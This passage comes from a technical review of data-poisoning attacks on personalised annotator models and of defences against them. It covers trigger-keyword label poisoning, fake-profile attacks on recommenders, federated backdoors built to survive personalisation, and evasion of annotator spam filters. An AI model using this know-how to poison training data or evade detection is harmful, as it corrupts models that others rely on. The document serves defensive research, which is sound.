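It did not remove the disadvantage entirely. Mokhberian and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels and everyone else. On MD-Agreement, the gap was 0.14 for separate layers, 0.06 for the added vector and 0.03 for the shared model. They describe the vector as fairer than both alternatives, which is true on their other two datasets but not on MD-Agreement.

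However, the largest study so far, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), found no significant tendency for algorithms to predict people with fewer labels less accurately. It tested 15 algorithms, including neural collaborative filtering, on 46 datasets.

That seems to contradict Sarumi and colleagues, but they measured how much a model improves over using the text alone when everyone supplies more labels, whereas Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people within the same dataset and measured total error. Someone with ten labels may get good predictions in a large dataset because the model has learned from everyone else. The improvement over the text alone is more relevant for a defence, since predictions learned from other people's labels can be affected by any poisoned ones.

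Lowmanstone and colleagues found that algorithms predict people less accurately the more those people disagree with others. A genuine annotator with unusual views therefore gets worse predictions even without poisoning. Attackers also disagree with others, at least while they are a minority, so the model may predict them poorly too, and whatever it fails to attribute to them can end up in the shared weights. Coordinated attackers may be an exception, since their labels resemble one another's.

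### People who are new to the model

Most of these studies test a model on new texts labelled by annotators it saw in training. Results for unseen annotators are much less encouraging. Orlikowski and colleagues found that neither IDs nor demographic attributes such as age and race gave Llama 3 a worthwhile gain for unseen annotators. Attributes helped somewhat for annotators seen in training, but mainly when a person's combination of them was unique and so worked as an ID.

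Personalisation can make predictions for new people worse. In Deng's sentiment data, accuracy for unseen annotators fell from 43.9% with the text alone to 40.8% with annotator vectors. On GoEmotions, it fell by less than a percentage point. A developer therefore cannot assume that a personalised model handles new people as a shared model would, although Mireshghallah and colleagues' model did.

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) tests this problem with a framework in which the annotators who supply most of the training data and the users who receive predictions are different people. When a user is represented only by an ID, the model receives a few labels from that user, either before or after training.

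One of the models they tested is a version of RoBERTa with ID tokens, based on Ferdinan and Kocoń's User-ID. The users' few labels were part of its training data. Lo and colleagues ran it once with test texts that were new to the model and once with other people's labels for those texts in the training data. The scores are F1:

| Dataset | New texts, no ID | New texts, ID | Texts others had labelled, no ID | Texts others had labelled, ID |
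|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, irony | 55.5 | 53.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| HS-Brexit, offensive tweets | 56.7 | 51.2 | 59.2 | 55.4 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 68.8 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| MD-Agreement, offensive tweets | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| DICES, safety of chatbot conversations | 34.0 | 43.4 | 44.0 | 45.6 |

On new texts, the ID clearly improved predictions only on DICES, where 123 people had each rated all 350 conversations. On HS-Brexit, it made predictions worse in both tests, although Sarumi and colleagues had found that a user token gained 9 points there. The difference is that they tested annotators who had supplied most of their labels for training.

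A company would usually deploy a sentiment model under these conditions, with many users who have given feedback a few times at most. If the ID has so little effect on predictions for these users, it can't help much to separate them from attackers.

### Past labels in the prompt

Since 2025, the best systems for predicting individual annotators' labels have often put each annotator's past labels in the prompt of a large language model. The two highest-ranked systems in a competition to predict individual labels on four datasets both used this method (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The second-placed system used ten examples per annotator (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*).

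An ID gives a model information about a person only if the model has been trained with that ID or the prompt includes examples of the person's labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats a prompt with an ID but no past labels as a test of the model's default behaviour, because nothing connects the ID to a person.

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the winning system. They took Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, and trained it first on more than 40 other datasets and then on the labels from each competition dataset. To predict a label, the system reads as many of that person's past labels as fit, about 16 for irony and 29 to 35 for the other tasks. They also removed parts of the system to measure their effect. The scores are errors, so lower is better:

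| | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Only one past label in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No training on the competition's labels | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |

Annotators' past labels mattered on all four datasets, while attributes such as age and gender hardly did. Even with past labels, predicting an individual's labels remains hard when many people each label a small part of the data. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the winning team was the only one that did significantly better than always choosing the most frequent label.

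The last row is the most interesting for defence because, without training on the competition's labels, the system's prediction for one person depends on that person's past labels and not on other annotators' labels. An attacker's labels enter only the attacker's own prompts, so spillover should be zero by design. Sorensen and Choi did not test the system against attackers, but their results show how this isolation would affect performance. On irony, the system would be no better than always choosing the most frequent label, and on sarcasm the error would rise from 0.156 to 0.191. Isolation would not measurably worsen results on the two smaller datasets. Without this training, a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights had a sarcasm error of 0.176, so a stronger model may reduce the loss further.

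The full system gives up this isolation, because it trains shared weights on everyone's labels, as User-ID and HuBi-Medium do.

Lo and colleagues tried a similar method with five of each user's past labels and no further training. It improved Llama 3.1 on four of their five datasets and Mixtral on three. On HS-Brexit, however, the method lowered Llama's F1 from 50.2 to 33.0.

### A good fit includes the attackers

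A personalised model confines a poisoned label by predicting it for the attacker and not for anyone else. It must fit individuals well to do this, but a model that fits them well also reproduces the attack accurately whenever it receives an attacker's ID.

Mokhberian and colleagues came close to testing this. They added 16 artificial annotators to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who always gave a different one. After training, the vectors of the two groups were clearly separate, even though nobody had marked which annotators were the contrarians.

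This was an easier task than detecting a trigger attacker, because the contrarians disagreed on every text. Each also labelled an eighth of the dataset, or about 1,200 texts on MD-Agreement, where real annotators averaged 60. The training procedure also explicitly pushed apart the vectors of annotators who disagreed about a text. Neither User-ID nor HuBi-Medium does this.

Distinct vectors also don't guarantee correct predictions. A contrarian answers "offensive" when most people say "not offensive" and vice versa, which a fixed offset can't represent. The experiment shows that the model separated the two groups' vectors, but not that it predicted the contrarians' labels or protected other annotators' predictions from them. Mokhberian and colleagues warn that "a coordinated and nefarious minority could have amplified sway" in their model, compared with one that focuses on the most prolific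 annotators.

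## Attack experiments on related systems and other defences

Apart from Ferdinan and Kocoń's two simulations, most experiments with malicious contributors whose identity the system knows come from other fields: crowdsourcing models that estimate each worker's reliability, recommender systems, and federated learning. Each resembles User-ID or HuBi-Medium in some ways, but the attackers' powers and the system's goal are often different.

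### Crowd layers

A crowd layer is an extra layer at the end of a neural network that absorbs each annotator's typical errors during training. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, designed it for data with several unreliable labels per item. The network first computes one list of probabilities that is the same for everyone, such as 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". The crowd layer then turns this list into a prediction of what a particular annotator will answer:

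```
prediction for annotator r = softmax( W_r σ )
```

Here `σ` is the shared list of probabilities, `W_r` is annotator r's table of weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Every table starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. If an annotator repeatedly labels cats as dogs, training can change that annotator's table instead of the shared network. After training, the developer removes the crowd layer and uses `σ` for everyone.

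The goal is therefore to predict one corrected label for everyone, whereas User-ID and HuBi-Medium predict each person's own label. A shared label has an advantage under attack, because people who have never annotated anything also get the corrected prediction. The disadvantage is that the method treats a genuine annotator's unusual reading as an error, as it would a poisoned label. A developer could also keep the crowd layer to predict individual annotators' labels, but Rodrigues and Pereira evaluated only the shared output.

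They tested the method on 25,000 photos of dogs and cats with five simulated annotators. One guessed at random. Another usually answered "dog", recognising 90% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats. A network reached 71.4% accuracy when trained on majority votes, 76.8% on labels from Dawid and Skene's method, 80.3% with the crowd layer and 84.9% on the true labels. The crowd layer recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to majority voting.

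The annotator who usually answered "dog" resembles an attacker who labels everything as negative. A trigger attacker is harder to correct, because `W_r`, like a confusion matrix, is the same for every item.

Rodrigues and Pereira also used film reviews, which are closer to sentiment analysis. For 1,500 reviews, 137 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, estimated the rating each reviewer had given the film. Workers gave about 54 answers each on average. R² for the true ratings was 31.5% when the network learned from the average answer, and 39.3% when the crowd layer gave each worker one fixed offset. Adding a scale factor for each worker lowered R² to 37.1%, and a scale factor without an offset gave 30.6%. Here too, an offset accounted for most of the gain, although these workers were not attackers.

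### Annotators who collude

Rodrigues and Pereira assume that random or adversarial annotators are not a vast majority, since otherwise their crowd layer would do no better than guessing. In *Multi-annotator Deep Learning*, Herde, Huseljic and Sick (2023) tested crowd layers where this assumption does not hold and proposed a successor, MaDL.

One of their datasets was CIFAR10, which has 60,000 small photos in ten categories. They began with ten simulated annotators of varying skill, including an adversarial one who gave the correct label only 5% of the time. Each annotator labelled a random fifth of the training photos. They then created two harder crowds by adding copies, meaning annotators who gave identical labels whenever they saw the same photo. The first crowd had 40 annotators, including three groups of 11 copies. One group was adversarial, one was usually wrong about half of the categories,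 and one was usually wrong about certain kinds of photo. The second crowd had 100 annotators, made up of the original ten and 90 who all shared the same random guesses.

| Accuracy on CIFAR10 | 10 annotators | 40, with three colluding groups | 100, with 90 identical guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.9% | 65.2% | 14.1% |
| Crowd layer | 83.3% | 85.0% | 57.6% |
| MaDL | 84.6% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
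| True labels | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.2% |

The 30 extra annotators in the second crowd made majority voting worse but improved the crowd layer's result. Many of their labels were wrong in a consistent way, so the model could learn the pattern and still get information from them. The 90 guessers supplied no information and outnumbered everyone else nine to one, which overwhelmed the crowd layer.

MaDL coped with the guessers because it also learns a vector for each annotator and gives less weight to annotators whose vectors resemble those of many others. In a test on images of letters, the average weight was 0.43 for a group of 11 copies and 4.06 for an independent annotator with a similar skill profile. The 90 guessers together had about as much weight as one ordinary annotator. Without these weights, MaDL's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 82.2% to 21.7%. The weights made no consistent difference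 with the crowd of 40.

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this approach of modelling the dependence between annotators from methods that treat colluders as outliers and filter them out. Neither is safe for sentiment labels without further checks. Genuine annotators from one community may share an unusual reading of a text, and a program that only compares labels could mistake their labels for copies. Trigger attackers collude only on texts that contain a keyword. Herde and colleagues point out that MaDL's weights for an annotator don't vary with the item, so the program would have to discount such an attacker's honest labels along with the poisoned ones.

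The same experiments provide some evidence on whether a model can learn that a person is reliable on some items and not on others. Two of the ten original annotators were right 95% of the time on five of ten kinds of item and only 5% of the time on the other five, much like a trigger attacker. Herde and colleagues compared versions of MaDL that do and do not let an annotator's reliability depend on the item:

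| Dataset | Approximate labels per annotator | Correctly judged annotations, reliability fixed | Correctly judged annotations, reliability varies | Accuracy of the shared labels, fixed and varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 3,000 | 69.1% | 76.6% | 93.3%, 93.5% |
| Clothing photos | 10,500 | 70.5% | 75.0% | 89.4%, 89.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 9,000 | 68.1% | 69.7% | 84.0%, 84.6% |

The middle columns show how often the model correctly predicted whether an annotator's label for a new item would be right. On the letters, the flexible version came close to the 77.0% that the same model reached when trained on the true labels. A model can therefore learn where an annotator is unreliable, but these annotators supplied thousands of labels each, whereas a tested annotator in Ferdinan and Kocoń's second simulation probably supplied about 67. Better predictions of annotators' reliability also hardly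 improved the final labels, since most items had other labels to learn from.

Herde and colleagues chose each model's settings and best training epoch using a validation set with true labels, which made up 5% of the data. Ferdinan and Kocoń's validation set included poisoned labels. A company that can check a few thousand labels itself could use Herde and colleagues' more favourable setup, but its "true" sentiment labels would only reflect how its checkers read the texts.

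A defence that works against one crowd can fail against another. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) proposed another successor to the crowd layer. The method matched or beat its competitors on handwritten digits with groups of five simulated annotators, including spammers. When Herde and colleagues ran it on photos of house numbers with the 90 guessers, it was right 18.9% of the time, about the same as majority voting, while the original crowd layer was right 90.8% of the time.

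### One reliability value per worker

Some crowdsourcing projects ask workers to compare two items instead of labelling one. For these projects, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a model that describes each worker with a single number:

```
P(worker s prefers item w to item l) = σ( β_s (r_w − r_l) )
```

In this formula, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and `r` is an item's score on a scale shared by all workers. The worker's reliability `β` is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for one who answers at random and −1 for an adversary who prefers the worse item. Like HuBi-Medium, the model multiplies a term for the person by a term for the item. When `β` is negative, the model can reverse the person's answers, so even an adversary's answers are useful.

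Shejole and colleagues tested the model on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looks older, made by 4,091 workers. They added four kinds of simulated workers: random guessers, people who always choose the same side of the screen, adversaries who invert their answers, and an equal mixture of all three. The added workers gave as many answers on average as the real ones and made up to 44.4% of the enlarged crowd. Models that estimated each worker's reliability held up best throughout, while the rankings from models without such estimates became much worse.

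Without the added workers, estimating reliability had raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%, partly because the project behind the dataset had already removed workers who failed on easy questions. User-ID's results on GoEmotions show a similar contrast, where the ID helped little on clean labels and much more in the first attack simulation. A small gain on clean data is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a model as a defence.

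A single number per worker, `β`, is not enough to describe a trigger attacker. Someone who answers about half of the items honestly and inverts the rest would get a `β` near zero. The model would then ignore all of this person's answers, which limits the damage but also discards the honest half. If only a few items trigger the attack, `β` stays close to 1 and the model gives the malicious answers almost full weight. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes an attack of this type, in which malicious workers blend in with normal ones and increase the error only for chosen items.

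Reliability estimates also need enough answers from each person. In simulations with artificial data, Shejole and colleagues spread 25,000 comparisons over 500 to 8,000 workers, so the average fell from 50 answers per worker to about 3. Every method did worse as the number of workers rose. This supports the concern that an attacker can hide by dividing the poisoned labels among many accounts.

### Fake profiles in recommender systems

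Recommender systems have the longest record of attacks on learned user vectors. A typical attacker wants the system to recommend a particular product, so they open accounts and use them to give it a high rating. They also rate other items so that the accounts look like those of normal customers. Security researchers call these "fake profile" or "shilling" attacks.

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked NeuMF, a neural recommender that learns vectors for every user and item. One part of the model takes the inner product of the user and item vectors, multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. Another part feeds them through a small neural network. HuBi-Medium has a similar structure, with a text in place of the item.

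Huang and colleagues added fake accounts equal to 5% of the number of real users and measured the share of real users whose ten recommendations then included the target item. In the simple attack, the fake accounts rated the target and a random selection of other items. In the optimised attack, a program chose the other items to increase the effect.

| Data and target item | Real users | Fake accounts | Users reached before | Simple attack | Optimised attack |
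|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm music, random artist | 701 | 35 | 0.24% | 2.16% | 2.43% |
| Last.fm music, unpopular artist | 701 | 35 | 0.03% | 1.18% | 1.61% |
| MovieLens-100K, random film | 943 | 47 | 0.25% | 0.78% | 1.51% |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular film | 943 | 47 | 0% | 0.25% | 2.06% |
| MovieLens-1M, random film | 6,040 | 302 | 0.17% | 0.69% | 0.99% |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular film | 6,040 | 302 | 0% | 0.24% | 0.60% |

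Giving every user a separate vector did not stop the spillover. On Last.fm, the attack made a random artist about ten times as visible, and the simple version was nearly as effective. The artist still reached only about 17 of the 701 users (2.43%). A recommender that showed everyone the same ten artists would have shown that artist to either nobody or all 701. Personalisation may have limited how far the attack spread, but the experiment did not include such a recommender for comparison.

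The design of the model suggests why the attack works. Suppose the vectors have two positions, one for rock and one for jazz. A fake account that rates popular rock albums highly gets a vector like that of a genuine rock fan, (1, 0). It also gives the target a high rating. To fit that rating, training moves the target's vector towards (1, 0), so the model predicts that genuine rock fans will like the target too. Keeping the attacker's vector separate from other users' vectors doesn't prevent this, because the false rating also changes the target's vector, which the model uses in its predictions for every user.

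This is the most relevant warning for HuBi-Medium, because trigger attackers also behave normally most of the time. Their honest labels on texts without a keyword give them user vectors similar to those of genuine annotators. If the vectors are too similar, the model can only fit the poisoned labels by changing shared parameters, such as the keyword's bias or the language model's representation of the keyword.

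Genuine labels for the same item counteract this, which may help explain why unpopular targets were easier to promote in relative terms. The unpopular artists on Last.fm had fewer than 12 genuine ratings, so 35 fake ones outnumbered them by about three to one. Another explanation, from Huang and colleagues, is that unpopular items have fewer related items competing for the same places in the list. A common word such as "government" resembles a popular item, and the name of a new product resembles an unpopular one. Ferdinan and Kocoń used only common keywords, so their simulations don't cover rare ones, which look most vulnerable here.

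How easily attackers could exploit a rare word depends on whether they can choose which texts they label. In a crowdsourcing project that assigns texts at random, attackers who make up 10% of the workforce supply about 10% of the labels, even for a rare word. In a system that learns from reports, ratings or thumbs-down votes, they can all label the same few texts and supply most of the labels for that word. The results for recommender systems therefore apply more directly to user feedback than to paid annotation.

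Newer attacks need fewer accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) promotes a target item through a second item that already appeals to the intended audience. The fake accounts choose both items, so the recommender learns to associate them. On a dataset of Amazon book purchases, with fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users, the target appeared in the top 20 recommendations of 1.14% of real users. With 0.05%, or 500 accounts on a platform with a million users, it still reached 0.38%. The closest comparable attack reached nobody at either level.

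Mao and colleagues assume that the attacker has part of the platform's data, and they did not test the attack against a platform's full set of fraud checks. The indirect method also carries over poorly to sentiment labels, because it depends on attackers creating new associations between items. Annotators who can only label existing texts cannot make two words occur together more often, but people who also write the reviews could.

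### Keeping part of the model private

Fake accounts are also a concern when users keep their data on their own devices, as Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*. In federated learning, participants send a server their changes to the model's weights, and the server combines them. In personalised federated learning, each participant also keeps a model, or some layers of one, that nobody else can change directly.

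The best-known personalised method to address attacks is Ditto, which Li, Hu and colleagues published in 2021. Each participant trains a private model with a penalty for moving away from the shared one. A small penalty is close to learning alone, and a large one reproduces the shared model. Under several kinds of attack, Ditto's private models stayed more accurate than a single shared model.

The made-up annotators from the earlier example show how the best penalty changes under attack. As before, an estimate from a genuine annotator's own *n* labels has a typical error of 0.4/√*n*. The shared model is off by an amount *b*. If the private prediction gives the shared model a weight of *w* and the annotator's own estimate the rest, then the best weight is

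```
w = (0.16/n) / (0.16/n + b²)
```

Let *b* be 0.05 without attackers, because genuine annotators differ a little, and 0.24 when attackers supply 30% of the labels:

| Own labels on keyword texts | Best weight without attack | Best weight under attack | Error under attack with the old weight | Error under attack with the new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
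| 100 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

A developer who chose the weight on clean data would lose much of the available protection, especially for people with many labels of their own. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* analysed this trade-off in general form. In practice, the developer does not know *b*, because measuring it requires labels from people known to be genuine.

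Experiments with trigger attacks suggest that the protection personalisation gives depends on which parts of a model participants share. In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested several attacks on image classifiers. Personalisation made the models much more robust when participants kept some layers private, but not when they shared the whole model and then adapted it to their own data. User-ID and HuBi-Medium are closer to the second arrangement, because all annotators share the language model and the final layers.

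*Bad-PFL* (2025) presents an attack designed to survive personalisation. Earlier attacks used artificial triggers, whose effect faded when participants trained further on their own clean data. The new attack builds its trigger from natural features that the model has to learn for its task anyway, so further training does not remove the effect. Ordinary words may have a similar advantage over artificial triggers in sentiment analysis. A sentiment model has to learn that "dumb" is often negative, so genuine labels partly support the weight changes caused by an attacker who exaggerates that association.

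Attackers in federated learning, however, are more powerful than malicious annotators, because they control both their training data and the changes they send to the server, and can usually add a trigger to the inputs. The federated results are therefore better evidence about which designs let attacks through than about how much damage annotators could do.

### Defences that ignore who gave the label

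A developer can also defend a sentiment model without knowing who supplied each label. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, which uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary that depends mainly on the examples near it. In each training round, FLORAL finds the examples with the most influence on the boundary, flips the labels of a random selection of them, and adjusts the classifier to the altered data. The final boundary then depends less on any small set of labels.

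Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews with one positive or negative label each. They flipped the labels of the training reviews that had the most influence on RoBERTa and measured accuracy on reviews with correct labels:

| Share of labels flipped | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Ordinary SVM | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
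| 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

FLORAL led RoBERTa by 9.2 points at the highest level, and the ordinary SVM led RoBERTa by 8.7. Most of the protection therefore came from using an SVM on top of RoBERTa's text representations, and the adversarial training added about half a point. The SVMs took these representations from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so part of their advantage may depend on how clean the fine-tuning labels were.

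With 25% of labels flipped, the undefended model lost only 5 points, whereas the shared model in Ferdinan and Kocoń's first simulation lost almost half of its R² with about the same share of poisoned labels. These results are compatible because errors too small to change a text's label also lower R². The attacks also differ. Bal and colleagues chose the flips using detailed knowledge of a model, which malicious annotators would lack, but did not tie them to a keyword, so their results don't show whether FLORAL would stop a model from associating a particular word with negative sentiment.

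Chuang, Huang and Li (2025) present *DINA*, a defence for companies whose own annotators may be sabotaging the data. They worked with chat messages from a Chinese online game, which annotators had labelled as spam or harmless. They attribute many of the wrong labels to annotators who feared that AI would replace them. DINA first trains several weak models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions to produce new labels. It then trains the main model with DivideMix, which separates probably clean labels from probably wrong ones. The last stage prepares the model for messages that spammers have disguised.

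DINA reached 90.3% accuracy on 1,000 messages labelled by two trusted experts, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary BERT model. When the researchers also altered the test messages to mislead the model, DINA scored 86.2% and BERT 79.8%. The result is unusual because the bad labels came from a real workplace, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from undoing sabotage. Only 8% of the training messages were labelled "spam", compared with half of the test messages. A model trained on such data tends to miss spam, and a method that corrects this would score better on the test even if nobody had poisoned the training data.

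DivideMix identifies suspicious labels by their loss, the size of the model's error on them. This works well for random mistakes, which are hard for a model to predict. When Chuang and colleagues flipped labels at fixed rates, DivideMix was the best of three existing methods as long as fewer than 70% of labels were wrong. But coordinated trigger attackers make predictable mistakes. In the earlier worked example with 30% attackers, the shared model predicts 0.44 for keyword texts. The squared error is 0.31 for both poisoned and genuine "negative" labels, so the loss cannot distinguish them. With 50% attackers, the prediction is 0.6. The error is then 0.16 for poisoned labels and 0.36 for genuine "not negative" labels, so a filter based on loss would discard the genuine labels. In both cases, the missing information is the annotator's identity.

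An older approach limits the influence of every training example. *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (2021) calls this gradient shaping. The training program caps how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise. This greatly weakened several trigger attacks on text classifiers, with a small loss of accuracy. It works best against attacks that rely on a few unusually influential examples. When a quarter of all labels push the model in the same direction, their combined effect can be large even if each one has little effect.

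No published study appears to compare FLORAL, DINA, gradient shaping or a crowd layer with User-ID or HuBi-Medium on the same poisoned data. The published scores aren't comparable because they come from different tasks and attacks. Even on a shared dataset, using only one measure would bias the comparison, since R² for individual labels favours the personalised models and accuracy against a single correct label would favour the others. A fair test would report both, along with how often the trigger keyword changes the model's prediction for genuine annotators and for people who have never labelled anything.

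## Evidence from real annotators: telling malice from disagreement

In the simulations, Ferdinan and Kocoń decided which annotators were malicious and how they behaved, but a developer working with real annotators knows neither. Studies of real annotators help only partly, because most show that someone's labels were bad but not why.

### Attackers and honest dissenters

Take a made-up pool of 1,000 annotators. Fifty are attackers who label every text containing "government" as negative, and another fifty honestly read all such texts that way. The other 900 call them negative 20% of the time. The table counts the people whose labels on government texts have all been negative so far:

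| Government texts labelled | Attackers | Honest dissenters | Others, by chance | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 180 | 18% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 7 | 47% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

With more labels, fewer ordinary annotators remain in the group by coincidence. But the share of attackers never rises above half, because attackers and dissenters give the same labels.

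One option is to ask annotators to review their own labels later. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use such reviews to separate mistakes from real differences in interpretation. In their framework, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on five things:

```
Y_ijt ~ f( μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt )
```

- `μ_j` is the reading of the item that annotators share.
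- `δ_ij` is the annotator's own stable departure from that reading.
- `β_j` is the difficulty of the item.
- `ρ_i` is the annotator's general tendency, such as being strict.
- `σ_ijt` is a momentary lapse, for example from tiredness.

Four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. An annotator who rejected their own earlier answer had made a mistake by their own standard.

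The odds of an error, measured against the consensus, were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. This figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the annotators' own answers. By the annotators' own standard, however, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items, where people mostly stood by their answers.

The framework has no term for malice. An attacker who still has the keyword list two months later will confirm every poisoned label, so the analysis would count the attack as a stable personal interpretation, `δ_ij`. Chew and colleagues warn that other causes, such as a shared rule of thumb, can produce the same statistical pattern as a genuine difference in perspective. A review of this kind can identify careless annotators, but it can't distinguish a disciplined attacker from a careful annotator.

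### What spam filters remove

Developers more often score annotators on a single round of labels and drop those with the lowest scores. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such filters on data that still contained known spammers' answers. They could use only two of the 22 datasets they considered. One was DICES-350, a set of chatbot safety ratings whose creators had marked 19 of the 123 annotators as spammers. The other surveyed 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) workers, 40 of them spammers, about their experiences on the site.

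The simplest filter scores each annotator by their average Cohen's kappa with everyone else in the pool. Kappa measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce. CrowdTruth also scores people by agreement, but counts disagreement less on ambiguous items. MACE assumes that each annotator either knows the right answer or picks one from a personal spamming pattern, and estimates how often each person does each.

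Fleisig and colleagues report how accurately each filter sorted people into spammers and others, from which we can calculate the minimum number of honest people removed. Compared with removing nobody, a filter makes one more correct decision for each spammer it removes and one fewer for each honest person. On the MTurk survey, no filter was more accurate than removing nobody at any setting, so at least half of the people removed were always honest. A developer who removed 40 workers, the true number of spammers, would have removed at least 20 honest ones and kept at least 20 spammers.

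The results on DICES were a little better. Using Cohen's kappa or MACE to choose which annotators to remove worked better than removing nobody, as long as less than 10% were removed. Both worked best at 2 to 4%, which is no more than five people. Using CrowdTruth soon gave worse results than removing nobody.

The filters also discarded people who disagreed. In both datasets, the answers to each question generally became more uniform as more people were removed, most of all with CrowdTruth. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average answers drifted away from those of the honest annotators.

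Fleisig and colleagues trace this to a wrong assumption about spammers. All three filters worked well on simulated spammers who answered at random. They did much worse on simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, although MACE found all of these on DICES. Most real spammers had answer patterns like those of honest annotators, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer.

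A personalised model may cope better with annotators who repeat one answer, because a fixed offset per person describes them fairly well. In tests by Lo and colleagues, DICES was the only dataset on which an ID clearly improved predictions for new texts. If their version included the 19 spammers, part of that gain may come from learning who always gives the same answer. An attacker who mislabels only texts containing a trigger would be harder to spot, and would probably pass all three filters.

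### ARTICLE and the consistent attacker

Any filter based on agreement penalises people in the minority. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) give the example of annotators from two countries at war who are asked which side is winning. If most of them come from one country, the filter will remove the others. Their method, ARTICLE (Annotator Reliability Through In-Context Learning), instead compares each annotator only with themselves.

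The method gives a language model ten of a person's labels and asks it to predict the rest. If the predictions have a low F1 score, the method treats the person as inconsistent and removes them. Dutta and colleagues tried it on two collections of comments labelled as offensive or not. At their preferred threshold of 0.45, it removed about 30% of annotators in one collection and 45% in the other, far more than the 5% at which the filters in the previous study began to distort the data.

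After this filtering, a language model predicted the majority views of Democrats, Republicans and independents better than it did after filtering with CrowdTruth. F1 was about 0.69 compared with 0.66 on the first collection, and 0.59 compared with 0.45 on the second. But the test labels also came only from the annotators who remained, and removing people who are hard to predict makes the remaining labels easier to predict. Dutta and colleagues did not check whether the people they removed were careless, and they acknowledge that the method cannot reliably tell justified disagreement from inconsistency.

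Whether an annotator is flagged also depends on the language model. Dutta and colleagues used Mistral and Llama 3 separately to flag the less predictable half of the annotators in the first collection. The two lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.60, so about three quarters of the people flagged by one model were also flagged by the other, compared with half if the models had chosen at random. The models may have disagreed partly because there were few labels per person. Annotators in that collection rated comments in sets of 20, so the method used only ten predictions for someone who had rated one set.

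A consistent attacker should pass this test whether trigger keywords are common or rare. Suppose half of the texts contain a keyword. The ten examples then include about five keyword texts, all labelled negative, and the language model has a fair chance of inferring the pattern and predicting the attacker's other labels correctly. If only 9% of texts contain a keyword, as in GoEmotions, the model will probably fail to infer the pattern, but it will be wrong on less than a tenth of its predictions.

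An attacker who poisons a random half of the keyword texts, as in the first simulation, is less predictable than a more thorough attacker and so would be more likely to fail the test. This is an inference from how ARTICLE works, since nobody appears to have tried it against deliberate attackers.

Test questions with known answers are more promising, and Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining them with other evidence, such as the time a person spends on each item. The questions could catch a trigger attack only if they contained the keyword. For example, "This guy made my day" is clearly positive, so an attacker who targets "guy" must either label it honestly or reveal the attack. But the developer doesn't know the keywords in advance.

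### Keeping everyone, and the cost

A personalised model seems to remove the need to decide whether an unusual annotator is malicious. It gives an honest dissenter predictions that suit them, whereas a filter would have thrown their labels away.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts by spammers, between late November 2017 and early 2018, to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Personalisation is appealing here because the spammers would have gained little if their reports had changed only their own filters.

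Giving attackers predictions that follow their own labelling pattern is harmless in that case, but not in every application. If a forum used each poster's own profile to decide whether their posts were offensive, attackers could train the model to approve whatever they wrote.

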